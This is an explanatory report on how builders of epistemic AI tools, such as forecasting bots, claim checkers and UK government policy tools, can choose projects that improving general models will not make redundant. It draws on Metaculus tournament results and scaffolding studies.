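# Choosing AI projects for better public reasoning that stronger general models will not make redundant

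## What epistemic AI projects are and why general models threaten them

Epistemic AI refers to AI systems and tools meant to help people work out what is true or what will happen. "Epistemic" is a term from philosophy that means "to do with knowledge". Some builders sell their tools. Others work for charities, research groups or governments and want the public, or those who decide on its behalf, to reason better. Nearly all of them build on a general model, a large AI model sold for all purposes, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable of these models, release new ones every few months, and each new model may do unaided what a tool's builders spent a year getting it to do.

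### Three examples and how they work

A forecasting system takes a question about the future and returns a probability. *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines one. A user asks how good British AI will be in two years, and the system turns this vague question into several precise ones whose answers people can later look up. For each, it finds a reference class (a set of similar past cases that gives a rough starting probability), searches for recent information and produces an estimate. It then uses these estimates to answer the original question and notes how the precise questions may differ from what the user had in mind. Forecasting suits this approach because the outcomes eventually become known, so developers have ground truth (answers known to be right) against which to train or score a system. Forethought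 already rated the systems of early 2026 as comparable to strong human forecasters.

A claim checker marks false or misleading statements in whatever a person is reading. The social network X has a version that relies mainly on people. Users write "community notes" on posts, and X displays a note if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), an earlier paper in the same series, extends the idea to the whole internet and adds a tool that highlights misleading rhetoric. The software would split a text into its stated and implied claims, fetch the relevant passages from the works it cites, run classifiers trained to spot faults such as selective quotation, and choose which few faults to show the reader. Forethought's rough cost estimate assumes five model calls per sentence, each using 1,000 tokens (fragments of words). An hour's reading,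 about thirty pages of twenty sentences, would then use 3 million tokens and cost at least a dollar, perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, at late-2025 prices. That is too expensive for checking everything one person reads, but affordable for a text that thousands will read.

Policy analysis tools do some of the reading that officials would otherwise do themselves. Consult, built by the British government's Incubator for AI, sorts replies to public consultations into themes. Central government receives around 23 million answers to consultation questions a year, and the Incubator's *Building better government* estimates that analysing them manually takes roughly 75,000 working days and costs roughly £20 million. *Insights*, the Incubator's collection of evaluations, reports a trial on a consultation about health and disability benefits in which 125 reviewers checked more than 85,000 answers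 and left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of them.

All three kinds of tool are built in much the same way. Each starts with a general model, sometimes with extra training for the task. The builders add scaffolding, which is the prompts, search tools, checks and program steps that make the model do one job better. They also add data that the model lacks and an interface, which may be a web page, a browser extension or a box in a program that people already use.

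Redbox, a chat tool that the Incubator made for British civil servants, had a simple form of this. When an official asked about a document, the program searched it for relevant passages and passed them to Claude, which wrote the reply. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* says the health service's main contribution was getting those replies to give correct references. Officials could later choose among several models. DSIT's *Redbox*, the science department's official record of the tool, notes that Redbox had clearance for sensitive government documents, which public chatbots did not. The Incubator had built everything around the models that did the reasoning, which other companies owned and kept replacing.

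### Why people worried about AI risk build these tools

Much of the writing on epistemic AI comes from people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They argue that hardly anyone in power wants AI systems to seize control or humanity to die out, so if either happens, the most likely reason is that somebody underestimated the danger. Lukas Finnveden made this argument in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) and estimated that the chance of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if people could be counted on to hold well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. That is one person's judgement, but it explains why someone mainly concerned with AI safety might spend a career on forecasting software.

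Timing also matters. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile published in September 2025 by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi starts from the possibility that AI will compress a century of progress into a decade. Governments would then have months to make decisions that used to take years. Better tools for judgement would be most valuable during that period and of little use if they arrived after it.

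This explains the interest in differential development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive by bringing protective abilities forward relative to dangerous ones. Suppose that rival states would agree to limit a dangerous kind of AI if each could check that the others were complying. An agreement would be possible if the means of checking arrived a few months before the dangerous system, but a few months after might be too late. Slowing the dangerous system would require the consent of companies or governments, whereas a single team can speed up a protective tool on its own.

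How much a team can speed up an application is uncertain. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that anyone is unlikely to bring an important application forward by decades, since the market builds most valuable things soon after they become possible. Forethought guesses that a team could speed up products with obvious buyers by a few weeks or months, and products that are harder to sell or imagine by many months or even years. As an example of a long delay, 80,000 Hours cites the mRNA technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists had proven by the mid-2000s but which reached the public as a vaccine only in late 2020.

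Differential development also assumes that people can advance protective abilities without advancing dangerous ones equally. Finnveden separated understanding the world (forecasting, policy, strategy, philosophy) from building new technology (software, AI research, biology, robots). Engineers can usually find out quickly whether a design works, describe it with precise mathematics and divide the work into specialised parts. People judging a foreign policy get slow, ambiguous feedback and have to combine messy evidence from many fields while correcting for political bias. Methods made for understanding the world may therefore help less with building technology. Finnveden held this view without much confidence, and progress in one area can clearly carry over to the other. An AI system that predicts well may also plan well, and 80,000 Hours lists planning among the abilities that could let AI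 disempower people. 80,000 Hours responds to this concern by arguing that a few small projects add very little to the billions already going into general AI. But a project too small to hasten dangerous AI may also be too small to hasten the protective kind, unless it does something those billions are not already funding.

### What happens when the general model catches up

Suppose four people spend a year building a claim checker for health news. At launch it catches 80% of the false statements in a test, while the best general model, simply asked to check the same articles, catches 50%. The tool's lead is 30 percentage points. Five months later, a frontier developer releases a model that catches 76%, and most of the checker's potential users already have that model on their phones.

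The checker works as well as it did at launch, but it now has less counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. For a reader who would otherwise have asked the general model, the checker used to catch 30 extra falsehoods in every hundred and now catches 4. Over its whole life, the project has contributed five months of much better checking, a small advantage after that, and whatever data, skills or user habits it leaves behind. If another group had been about to launch a similar checker two months after the first, the project's contribution of much better checking would shrink from five months to two. For this reason, 80,000 Hours warns that work companies already have a commercial reason to do will probably have less counterfactual impact, however useful the product.

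Something close to this happened to Redbox. More than 6,000 civil servants used it, in 150,000 chats, before the Incubator retired it in 2025. *Building better government* attributes the decision to Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini becoming widely available across government. Once officials had general products that did the same things, Redbox gave most of them little they would otherwise have lacked, even though no single new model had beaten it.

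The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version of Redbox when the Incubator retired the original code. The department had taken the code in 2024, got it running within a month and spent two years adapting it to its own work. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes the resulting tool, which checks draft submissions to ministers and extracts information on companies from internal databases. An estimate of Redbox's counterfactual impact therefore has to include this tool, which might have taken longer to build from scratch. It is hard to tell how much that adds, because Dennen and Chernbumroong work on the tool and their evidence that it helps is mainly one policy adviser's praise.

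By May 2026 the government had also closed Parlex, a research assistant for parliamentary debates and committee hearings. Parlex had over 700 active users and had reached the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office only in November 2025. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that the minister Ian Murray listed Parlex and Redbox among the closed pilots in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that several of the pilots were "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". Murray did not say which ones, and he also wanted to move the staff to problems in housing and education, so the letter does not prove that a general model could do everything Parlex did. Consult, from the same Incubator, kept its funding.

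### The debate over which projects to choose

Little has been written about how to pick projects that avoid this fate. The first work was Forethought's *Project ideas* (January 2024), in which Finnveden listed things people might build and argued for starting soon, because trust takes years to earn and whoever fills a niche first may keep an advantage. In the August essay, Finnveden added that projects should be durable, meaning that they keep their value as general models improve, because more computing power or better-funded competitors would overtake the others.

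On this basis, Forethought proposed in March 2025 that around 30% of the people working to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent disaster) should move to speeding up helpful AI applications. Six months later, 80,000 Hours was more reserved, wanting a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people in the field and expecting some of the work to have very little effect.

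Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens when AI does most of the development work. Forethought writes that the main obstacle to a good epistemic tool two years earlier was the quality of the models, but now it is the effort of building, because many useful tools are possible and nobody has made them. Once AI systems can design and program such tools, building them will take little effort, and the scarce resources will be computing power, users' trust and ground truth. If this is right, a year's head start in software will be worth less and less, even to a team whose tool no general model has yet matched.

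These writings come from a small circle. Forethought hosts Finnveden's essays, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its profile draws extensively on Forethought's work, so their agreement counts for less than the agreement of independent groups would. They were also giving advice in advance, before many projects had lived or died by it. Their advice amounts to four rules:

- Serve a few people whose decisions matter, such as senior officials or the leaders of frontier developers, before trying to reach the general public.
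- Stay independent of the frontier developers, so that the project can act as an outside checker, an organisation that tests or rates AI systems and does not belong to the company that made them.
- Collect ground truth and a track record (a public history of dated claims or forecasts scored against what happened), because both take time to accumulate and a better model does not supply them.
- Take on work that earns little, because companies have the least reason to do it.

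The rules can conflict. Finnveden saw advantages in placing some projects inside frontier developers, where staff can use unreleased models and work close to people who make very important decisions, but a team there gives up its independence. Not everyone treats durability as essential, either. Forethought would accept scaffolding that the next generation of models is certain to make obsolete, if the improvement comes at a critical time or helps produce something longer-lived, such as good data.

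## How a better general model makes a project redundant

A tool faces other threats besides a general model that catches up with it. A richer company may build the same product, or AI may make such tools so cheap to build that starting early gives little advantage. A charitable project may also have made little difference from the start, because it displaced work that companies would have done anyway. Guarding against one of these dangers often leaves a project exposed to the others.

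### More computing power solves the problem

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave this danger its usual name in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power end up far ahead of methods that rely on what people know about a subject. Building researchers' own knowledge into a system always helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who instead spend much more computation on search (trying out huge numbers of possibilities) and learning (from data or practice games). Researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if computing power will stay the same, when far more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

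Most computer-chess researchers had worked on programs that used human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden applied this lesson by asking whether a problem would solve itself once more computing power was available. The forecasting system sketched earlier looks for similar past cases at a fixed step. Finnveden expected future systems to use such cases too, but to decide for themselves when to look for them, so time spent writing a fixed sequence of steps would eventually be wasted. Finnveden preferred projects such as having AI systems write large numbers of forecasting questions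 and later look up the outcomes, because more computing power produces more questions and lets a model learn more from them.

Recent experiments partly support this view of scaffolding. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared elaborate published scaffolding with one long session in which the same model could read files, write files and run code. Both attempted past data-science competitions with the same hardware and time limit. With the model GLM 5.2, the single session reached medal standard in 62.5% of the competitions, and the best published system did so in 47.1%. An elaborate system did better only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and by a margin that could be due to chance.

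*Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Anthropic, explains that scaffolding becomes outdated because it contains assumptions about what a model cannot do. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish jobs too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle, so Anthropic's engineers added resets. They had to revisit the assumption behind those resets when they ran the same scaffolding with Claude Opus 4.5.

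Other scaffolding has remained useful as models improved. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested AI systems on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Scaffolding designed for these games still beat a general-purpose setup when both used the recent GPT-5.6-sol. The scaffolding only organised the play and supplied no extra facts about the rules. In a further test, using a fixed script to control when a lost game was restarted closed 34% to 60% of the gap by itself. The better results took more computation, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

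The difference between the two studies may come from their tasks. Brilliantov and colleagues attribute their result to developers now training models to write and run code, whereas the games are meant to be unfamiliar. If so, scaffolding loses its value soonest on tasks that developers train models to do.

### Better-funded builders do the same thing for profit

Finnveden's other test was whether industry already had strong reasons to solve the problem. AI agents that can work for longer, or operate software made for people, would greatly improve epistemic tools. Finnveden advised against working on such agents because large companies would do so anyway, with far more money. Companies can make a project redundant even where the bitter lesson does not apply, because they can hire specialists for jobs that need years of painstaking work. Redbox is closer to this case, since Microsoft and Google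 sold products that did much the same things.

Companies other than frontier developers can also compete with a project. OpenEvidence, a commercial service that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, estimates that 40% of physicians use it. A charity with a similar tool would have to beat both OpenEvidence and the general models, and researchers disagree about which is better. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, in which three general models beat OpenEvidence on all three tests. One test used 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

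Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, a study with 149 physicians. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's answers won 25 percentage points more often than they lost against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. But OpenEvidence ran the survey, the questions came from its own users, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence accuses the NYU researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, and they say they disclosed what the rules required. A prospective builder can conclude little from either study about how long a specialised tool stays ahead.

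Even so, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the NYU result unsurprising. It gave general models' advantage over specialized tools as one big reason why Emergent Ventures, a grant programme, quickly turns down a fairly large number of proposals.

### AI makes the tool cheap to copy

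The builders of a tool that has no competitors today may still lose their advantage when it becomes easy to copy. In a 2026 essay on automated development, Forethought expects computing power, trust and ground truth to become the scarce inputs. Computing power becomes scarce because it replaces engineers. Whoever can pay for enough of it can run AI systems that design a tool, test it and train a specialised model for it. Rich organisations could then quickly build what took a small charity years.

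Trust remains scarce because people adopt tools they trust, and a tool gains more trust once many people have adopted it. Forethought worries that an early but mediocre tool could keep its position this way after better ones appear, especially if it recommends itself and criticizes competing tools.

Ground truth is plentiful for some tasks and very hard to get for others. AI systems write code well partly because a computer can quickly check whether code works, but there is no such check for whether a philosophical distinction has made a question clearer or only feels satisfying. Builders can ask people to judge, but once AI does the rest of the work, human judgment becomes expensive by comparison.

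An experiment in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) suggests how easy copying may become. Strong models wrote scaffolding for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without using human engineering made for the task. The weaker model scored 0.489 on its own and 0.939 with scaffolding inspired by human methods. The best AI-written scaffolding raised its score to 0.912, which is 94% of the improvement from the human-inspired scaffolding. The average over 72 runs was about 61%, but a builder who can run many attempts can keep the best one.

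If a job will soon take almost no effort, waiting may be the best plan. Forethought made this point in 2025, arguing that people who wait can spend the time on something else. The argument fails if people need the tool before the job becomes that easy.

### The market adjusts

Suppose a foundation pays for a claim checker, so a start-up that had planned to make one builds something else. A year later readers have one claim checker, just as they would have had without the foundation. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes this as displacement, in which the market returns to the course it would have taken unless the charitable funder keeps intervening. Displacement is harder to notice than the other dangers because no rival product appears, and the checker may have many users even though its counterfactual impact is close to zero.

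Forethought still sees a role for charitable work. Companies may take a year or two to adjust, and funders can choose applications that companies have little reason to build, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments with human participants. A project can also build a demonstration in the hope that companies will copy it. Such a project succeeds if a company builds a competing product sooner than it otherwise would have.

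Markets may also make AI systems somewhat more truthful without charitable work. A reader who replied to Forethought's 2026 essay was somewhat optimistic that businesses, as they use AI more widely, will demand correct systems over merely pleasant ones. That demand would reduce the value of charitable work on the general accuracy of AI answers, but it would give companies little reason to check claims that no customer pays to have checked.

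### Whether a better model replaces the main asset

A builder can prepare for most of these dangers by asking whether a better model would replace the project's main asset or make it more valuable. Economists would call the asset a substitute for the model in the first case and a complement in the second. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) applied this idea to AI, which it treats as a fall in the cost of prediction. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and its complements gain value. *AIs, predictions and judgment*, a blog post on a talk by the economist Ajay Agrawal, gives an example of substitutes from photography, where parts for film cameras lost value because digital cameras did the same job.

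A prompt chain, a fixed series of instructions that leads a model through a task, usually makes up for something the model does badly. The next model may do it well.

An interface is harder to classify. A browser extension that highlights dubious claims becomes more useful when a better model chooses the claims, so in that sense it is a complement. But AI also makes interfaces easy to copy, and a general product may offer its own interface in the same place. A good interface can still keep users for a time. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician whom Spichak interviewed, gets better answers from OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, than from general models, partly because its layout suits clinicians and it gives references. Another physician, Adam Rodman, uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses, where layout and references matter most, but takes difficult cases to a general model.

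A private dataset becomes more valuable as models improve if it holds information they cannot find or work out elsewhere. A stronger model can draw more conclusions from the same data, such as records of which expert warnings proved right. Forethought prefers good datasets to scaffolding for a particular model because datasets depend less on how current systems work. It cites automatic translation, where deep learning made generations of earlier tools obsolete.

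A trusted name also becomes more valuable as models produce more claims than readers can check, but only if readers trust it for more than having the best software. If they trust a checker only because it has been the most accurate, they will switch to a more accurate model when one appears.

Legal access to restricted data gives a project the same kind of advantage as a private dataset, as long as others lack that access. Permission to analyse confidential tax records, for example, becomes more valuable as models get better at analysing them. Redbox had this kind of advantage because it was cleared for sensitive documents, but it still became redundant.

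Complements can also become substitutes. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) modelled a choice between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on how things turn out. Prediction means estimating which outcome is likely, and judgement means putting in the effort to work out how good or bad each would be. Each makes the other more valuable, but only if judgement is not too difficult. Agrawal also describes AI systems that observe people's decisions until they can predict them, and then make those decisions themselves. A project built on expert judgement might therefore gain from several generations of models, then lose its advantage to one that had learned from its experts.

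### What a lead is worth

Classifying the asset does not show whether a project is worth its cost. For that, a builder can estimate its counterfactual value, which is the lead in each month, multiplied by how much is at stake in that month and added up:

V = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

L is the lead, and w is the weight given to the month. The lead is zero once the general model catches up. If people would otherwise use a rival tool that is better than the general model, the builder should measure the lead against that tool.

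A hypothetical claim checker would score 12 points more than today's best general model, which gains 1 point a month. If the checker existed today, its lead would last 12 months and average 6 points, giving it a value of 72 point-months when every month has a weight of 1. If it takes 6 months to build, its lead at launch will be 6 points. That lead will last 6 months and average 3 points, which makes 18 point-months, so the delay halves the lead and removes three quarters of the value.

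In general, a design that takes b months to build and starts A points ahead of a model that gains r points a month is worth (A − rb)² ÷ 2r point-months, provided it is still ahead at launch. Because the lead at launch is squared, delay greatly reduces this value, as the table shows.

| Months of building | Model's monthly gain | Lead at launch | Value in point-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 12 points | 72 |
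| 3 | 1 point | 9 points | 40.5 |
| 6 | 1 point | 6 points | 18 |
| 6 | 2 points | 0 points | 0 |

Real leads shrink in jumps when developers release new models, and researchers have begun to measure these leads for forecasting systems. The weight given to each month can matter as much as the lead, so a short lead can be enough, but only if it comes at the right time. Suppose the first month after the six-month build counts ten times as much as each of the others, because a government is using the checker to decide on a treaty. The total rises from 18 to 67.5. If the government decides seven months after launch instead, the checker contributes nothing to the decision, because its lead is gone by then.

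The result changes again if the builders can move their scaffolding to each new model. If it adds 12 points to whichever model runs it, the checker launches with its full lead despite the six months of building, and is worth 72 point-months in its first half-year instead of 18. Some evidence suggests that scaffolding can transfer in this way. Rodionov changed one instruction so that the model would stop and report when it was in difficulty, and a simple program then told it to continue. This raised average scores on the games by 1.4 to 7.3 points with both GPT-5.5 and the later GPT-5.6-sol. *AgentSynth* (2025) reports that one planning and self-checking scaffold roughly doubled the success of two weaker models on the easiest computer tasks, and that newer models using it scored highest.

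However, the added points are unlikely to stay constant. *AI4AI at Test-Time* found that scaffolding helps less as the underlying model improves, because fewer errors remain to correct, and that it may even change answers that were already right. If the checker's 12 points shrank by half a point a month after launch, its lead would last two years and total 144 point-months. Somebody would also have to pay to test and adjust it for every new model. Moving to new models doesn't help against a rival product either. The government closed Redbox even though officials could choose among several models in it.

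### An asset that a developer can buy

Some assets gain value with every new model but give a project no lasting lead, because a frontier developer can buy them. For example, a charity might pay experts for five years to rule on 50,000 health claims and write down their reasons. Stronger models learn more from these rulings, so the collection complements better models. But if a developer licenses the rulings and trains its next model on them, the charity's own claim checker loses its lead.

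Selling its rulings to the developer of a general model might be a bad bargain for a company, but a charity that wants people to have accurate health information may do very well, since everyone who uses the model gets better answers. The value of the sale depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. If the rulings make the model 5 points better, and the developer could have hired experts to produce equally good ones in 4 months, the sale is worth 20 point-months for each user, and the model may have thousands of times as many users as the charity's checker. If the developer could not have obtained such rulings for years, the sale is worth far more.

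Other assets lose their value when a developer gets hold of them. Test questions are an example, because a model trained on the answers may score well without being able to do the task. Peer reviewers raised this problem with the NYU study's two published sets of medical questions, and the researchers responded by adding the 100 questions based on real queries. An organisation's reputation for judging AI companies impartially would also suffer if one of those companies bought the organisation. A charity that owns such an asset has to be able to refuse to sell it, even when the developer offers more money than the charity could raise any other way.

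## Forecasting systems measured against the models beneath them

Among epistemic tasks, forecasting has the best measurements of how far special-purpose tools outperform general models. Most test questions resolve within months, meaning their outcomes become known and are recorded. A tool and the general model inside it can therefore answer the same questions and receive comparable scores. The main evidence comes from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

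### How the Metaculus tournaments work

Metaculus has held tournaments for AI forecasters since 2024 and now calls the programme FutureEval. It has three parts: a leaderboard of major models that all use one fixed prompt, tournaments in which developers enter their own forecasting bots, and human forecasts for comparison (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026).

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament of early 2026, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions for $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus released one question every two hours and closed each after an hour and a half. Questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what petrol would cost on average in April.

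Every question was about something that had not happened yet. Testing a bot on past events is quicker, but the model's training data may include the outcome, or its search may find an article written afterwards. Several papers that used such tests report that AI matches superforecasters, people with a proven record of being among the most accurate forecasters. In a synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, Metaculus (2026) does not consider those results conclusive.

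Metaculus also enters dozens of its own bots as a baseline. Nearly all of them search for news, give a model the same prompt of about thirty lines, collect five forecasts and submit a combined forecast. The prompt has the model consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome might come about. Since the bots differ mainly in their models, the gap between a developer's bot and the baseline on the same model measures what the developer's scaffolding adds. The baseline includes a little scaffolding, so the gap would probably be wider against a model with no access to news.

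For the human comparison, Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters ("Pros") for their records and clear reasoning, and had them answer 99 of the same questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. The bot team was the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

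Metaculus ranks bots by peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster did than the others on the same questions. Zero is average and higher is better. For two teams facing a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the calculation is:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance and the Pros gave it 75%, the bots score −22 if it happens. If it does not happen, the bots score +47, because they gave the actual outcome 40% and the Pros gave it 25%. A team can therefore lose most of the questions and still have an average score of zero.

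### From better models to better scaffolding

In the first four tournaments, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the choice of model mattered most. Metaculus's simple bots finished 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd. After the third tournament, Wilson and Bash of Metaculus concluded that prompting and other scaffolding brought only marginal gains. However, most developers had avoided OpenAI's o1 because of its cost, so that tournament had mostly compared simple bots on a strong model with elaborate bots on weaker ones. Wilson and Bash acknowledged that they did not know how well o1 would do with good scaffolding.

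The same tournaments show how fast a bot falls behind if its builder keeps the same model. Metaculus's bot based on GPT-4o came 4th in its first season, 17th in the next and 44th, second to last, in the one after that.

By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus's survey were using a frontier model. Metaculus reported that, with the differences between models mostly gone, the choice of scaffolding made a much larger difference. The five best scaffolded bots beat the baseline on the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 points per question. Under the scoring formula, where the baseline gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, these bots would typically have given it 63% to 67%.

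The successful bots mostly searched more and averaged more forecasts. Prize winners made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others, and 86% of them combined several forecasts. Some capped their probabilities so that one misread question could not ruin their score for the season. These methods are public and fairly cheap. The fifteen best-placed winners spent about $1.40 per question.

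The best baseline bot fell to 14th place in fall 2025 and 18th in spring 2026, which Metaculus takes as a sign that scaffolding is still improving. But the field grew from 134 bots to 173 between those seasons, so both places are about a tenth of the way down the table. Developers could also switch to newer models during the season, while the baseline bots kept the same ones. Nine of the ten best-placed outside developers who answered the spring survey used GPT-5.4, whereas the best baseline bot ran on GPT-5.1, so some of the developers' lead that season may have come from the model.

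More computation can add about as much as scaffolding does. The baseline bot running GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 against other baseline bots at high reasoning effort and 4.6 at the standard setting. Metaculus compared eight such pairs, and the higher setting won every time. The gap of almost 7 points for GPT-5.1 falls within the 5 to 11 points by which the best scaffolded bots beat their baseline, although the two figures come from contests against different sets of bots. A user can get this improvement by changing a setting and paying for the extra computation.

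### The nine-month estimate

Metaculus expresses the value of scaffolding in months of model progress. The models' baseline scores rise by about 0.9 points a month, so the 5 to 11 points that good scaffolding adds equal roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. Metaculus's published figure of nine months is the middle of that range.

The estimate is probably too high, because Metaculus picked the five best bots after seeing the scores, and top-scoring bots have usually been lucky as well as good. A leading bot's average score in spring 2026 had a 95% confidence interval about 8.5 points wide. If 134 equally skilled bots had scores that uncertain, the top five would finish 4 to 5 points above their true level by luck alone. Real bots differ in skill, so luck explains less than that, but it could still account for much of a 5-point lead.

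The spring results suggest that much of the lead is real. Six of the ten best bots on the bot-only questions were also among the ten best bots on the 99 questions shared with the Pros. If the rankings were pure luck, about one bot at most would be expected to make both lists. None of Metaculus's baseline bots made the top ten on the shared questions.

The conversion is also somewhat uncertain. Peer scores depend on who else is competing, so a point in one tournament may not equal a point in another. Models also do not improve steadily. In spring 2026 the baseline with GPT-5.2 scored lower than the one with the older GPT-5.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

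Even if the nine-month figure is right, it measures how long a builder could stay ahead without changing the model. An 8-point lead that shrank steadily to zero over that time would total 36 point-months. If the builder could move the scaffolding to each new model and keep the full lead, the total would be 96 point-months in the first year alone.

Metaculus expects the gains from scaffolding to compound with the gains from better models. Between fall 2025 and spring 2026, developers kept their lead over the baseline while everyone's models improved, which is consistent with that expectation. This is weak evidence because many developers changed their bots between seasons and new ones joined. A proper test would run one unchanged scaffold on several generations of models and compare it with the baseline for each. The earlier finding from *AI4AI at Test-Time* that scaffolding helps less as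 models improve is a reason to expect the gains from scaffolding to shrink somewhat.

### How much work a good bot takes

In the fall 2025 survey, the time developers spent on their bots barely correlated with the bots' scores (r = 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Some bots in the top ten took under 40 hours to build, and others took more than four months of full-time work.

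This result is weaker than it looks because 29 of the 39 respondents were prize winners, whom Metaculus requires to answer its survey. The survey is optional for everyone else. Comparing mostly successful bots can hide the effect of effort. Most of the non-winners who replied had spent very little time, and every respondent who reported more than 80 hours had won money.

Metaculus found a stronger relationship in its spring 2026 survey, with a correlation of 0.32 between development hours and score. That correlation would be statistically significant on its own, but Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the highest correlation with score, at 0.42. A builder probably needs to do some basic engineering, but there is little evidence that six more months of it would reliably produce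 a better bot.

If good bots are that easy to build, any single one has little counterfactual impact. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026, and Metaculus could not clearly separate any of the ten from the others. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points and the runner-up 18.3, a gap that equals about three weeks of model progress at 0.9 points a month. Without GreeneiBot2, people who wanted good forecasts would have lost very little by using the runner-up, provided its makers offered it to the public. A charity could also start from the code of nostreambot, an open-source entry that came 11th.

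### Bots against professional forecasters

The bot team clearly trailed the Pros until mid-2025, then nearly caught up. Metaculus noted at the time that the first four results showed no clear trend.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval | Highest-placed baseline bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 4th |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 6th |
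| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 1st |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 2nd |
| Fall 2025 | – | – | 14th |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 18th |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – | – |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%. The Pros still did better on 64% of the questions that season, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

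*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap between the Pro and bot teams cannot be distinguished from chance (p = 0.935), nor can the change since spring. The teams may still differ, since the spring interval alone includes a Pro advantage of almost 5 points. Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

In May 2026, Metaculus put the best general models using the simple baseline prompt about 16 points behind the Pros. It extended the trend in a straight line and projected that these models would overtake the Pros around June 2027. The bot team had come close to the Pros more than a year before that date, but it had the benefit of pooling. The top spring bot scored −4.51 against the Pros when it competed alone.

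The blogger Scott Alexander expects general models to catch up sooner. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he estimates that ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasters and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026. The six-month estimate agrees with the lower end of the range from Metaculus's tournaments, but he does not explain how he worked it out.

Both kinds of system have also competed with people in the Metaculus Cup. Metaculus (2026) calls the Cup its most popular tournament for humans, and lets bots enter but not win prizes. The spring 2026 Cup had about fifty questions, and Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen, a forecasting company, came third. A baseline bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, and also 33rd of the 54 who answered more than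 three quarters of the questions.

On 20 August, near the end of the summer Cup, a bot named laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. In November, Alexander cited the Cup as one of the contests in which AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans. The Cup has so few questions that luck strongly affects the rankings. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) likens such standings to exhibition matches. De Neufville has worked with Preseen, and so is unlikely to be biased against the bots. Metaculus has scheduled the next Cup to end on 1 January 2027.

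### ForecastBench and developers' own entries

ForecastBench compares AI systems directly with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from data series such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half, market questions, come from prediction markets (where people trade on outcomes) and other forecasting sites. Entrants to the main leaderboard may use any tools, extra training or combination of models.

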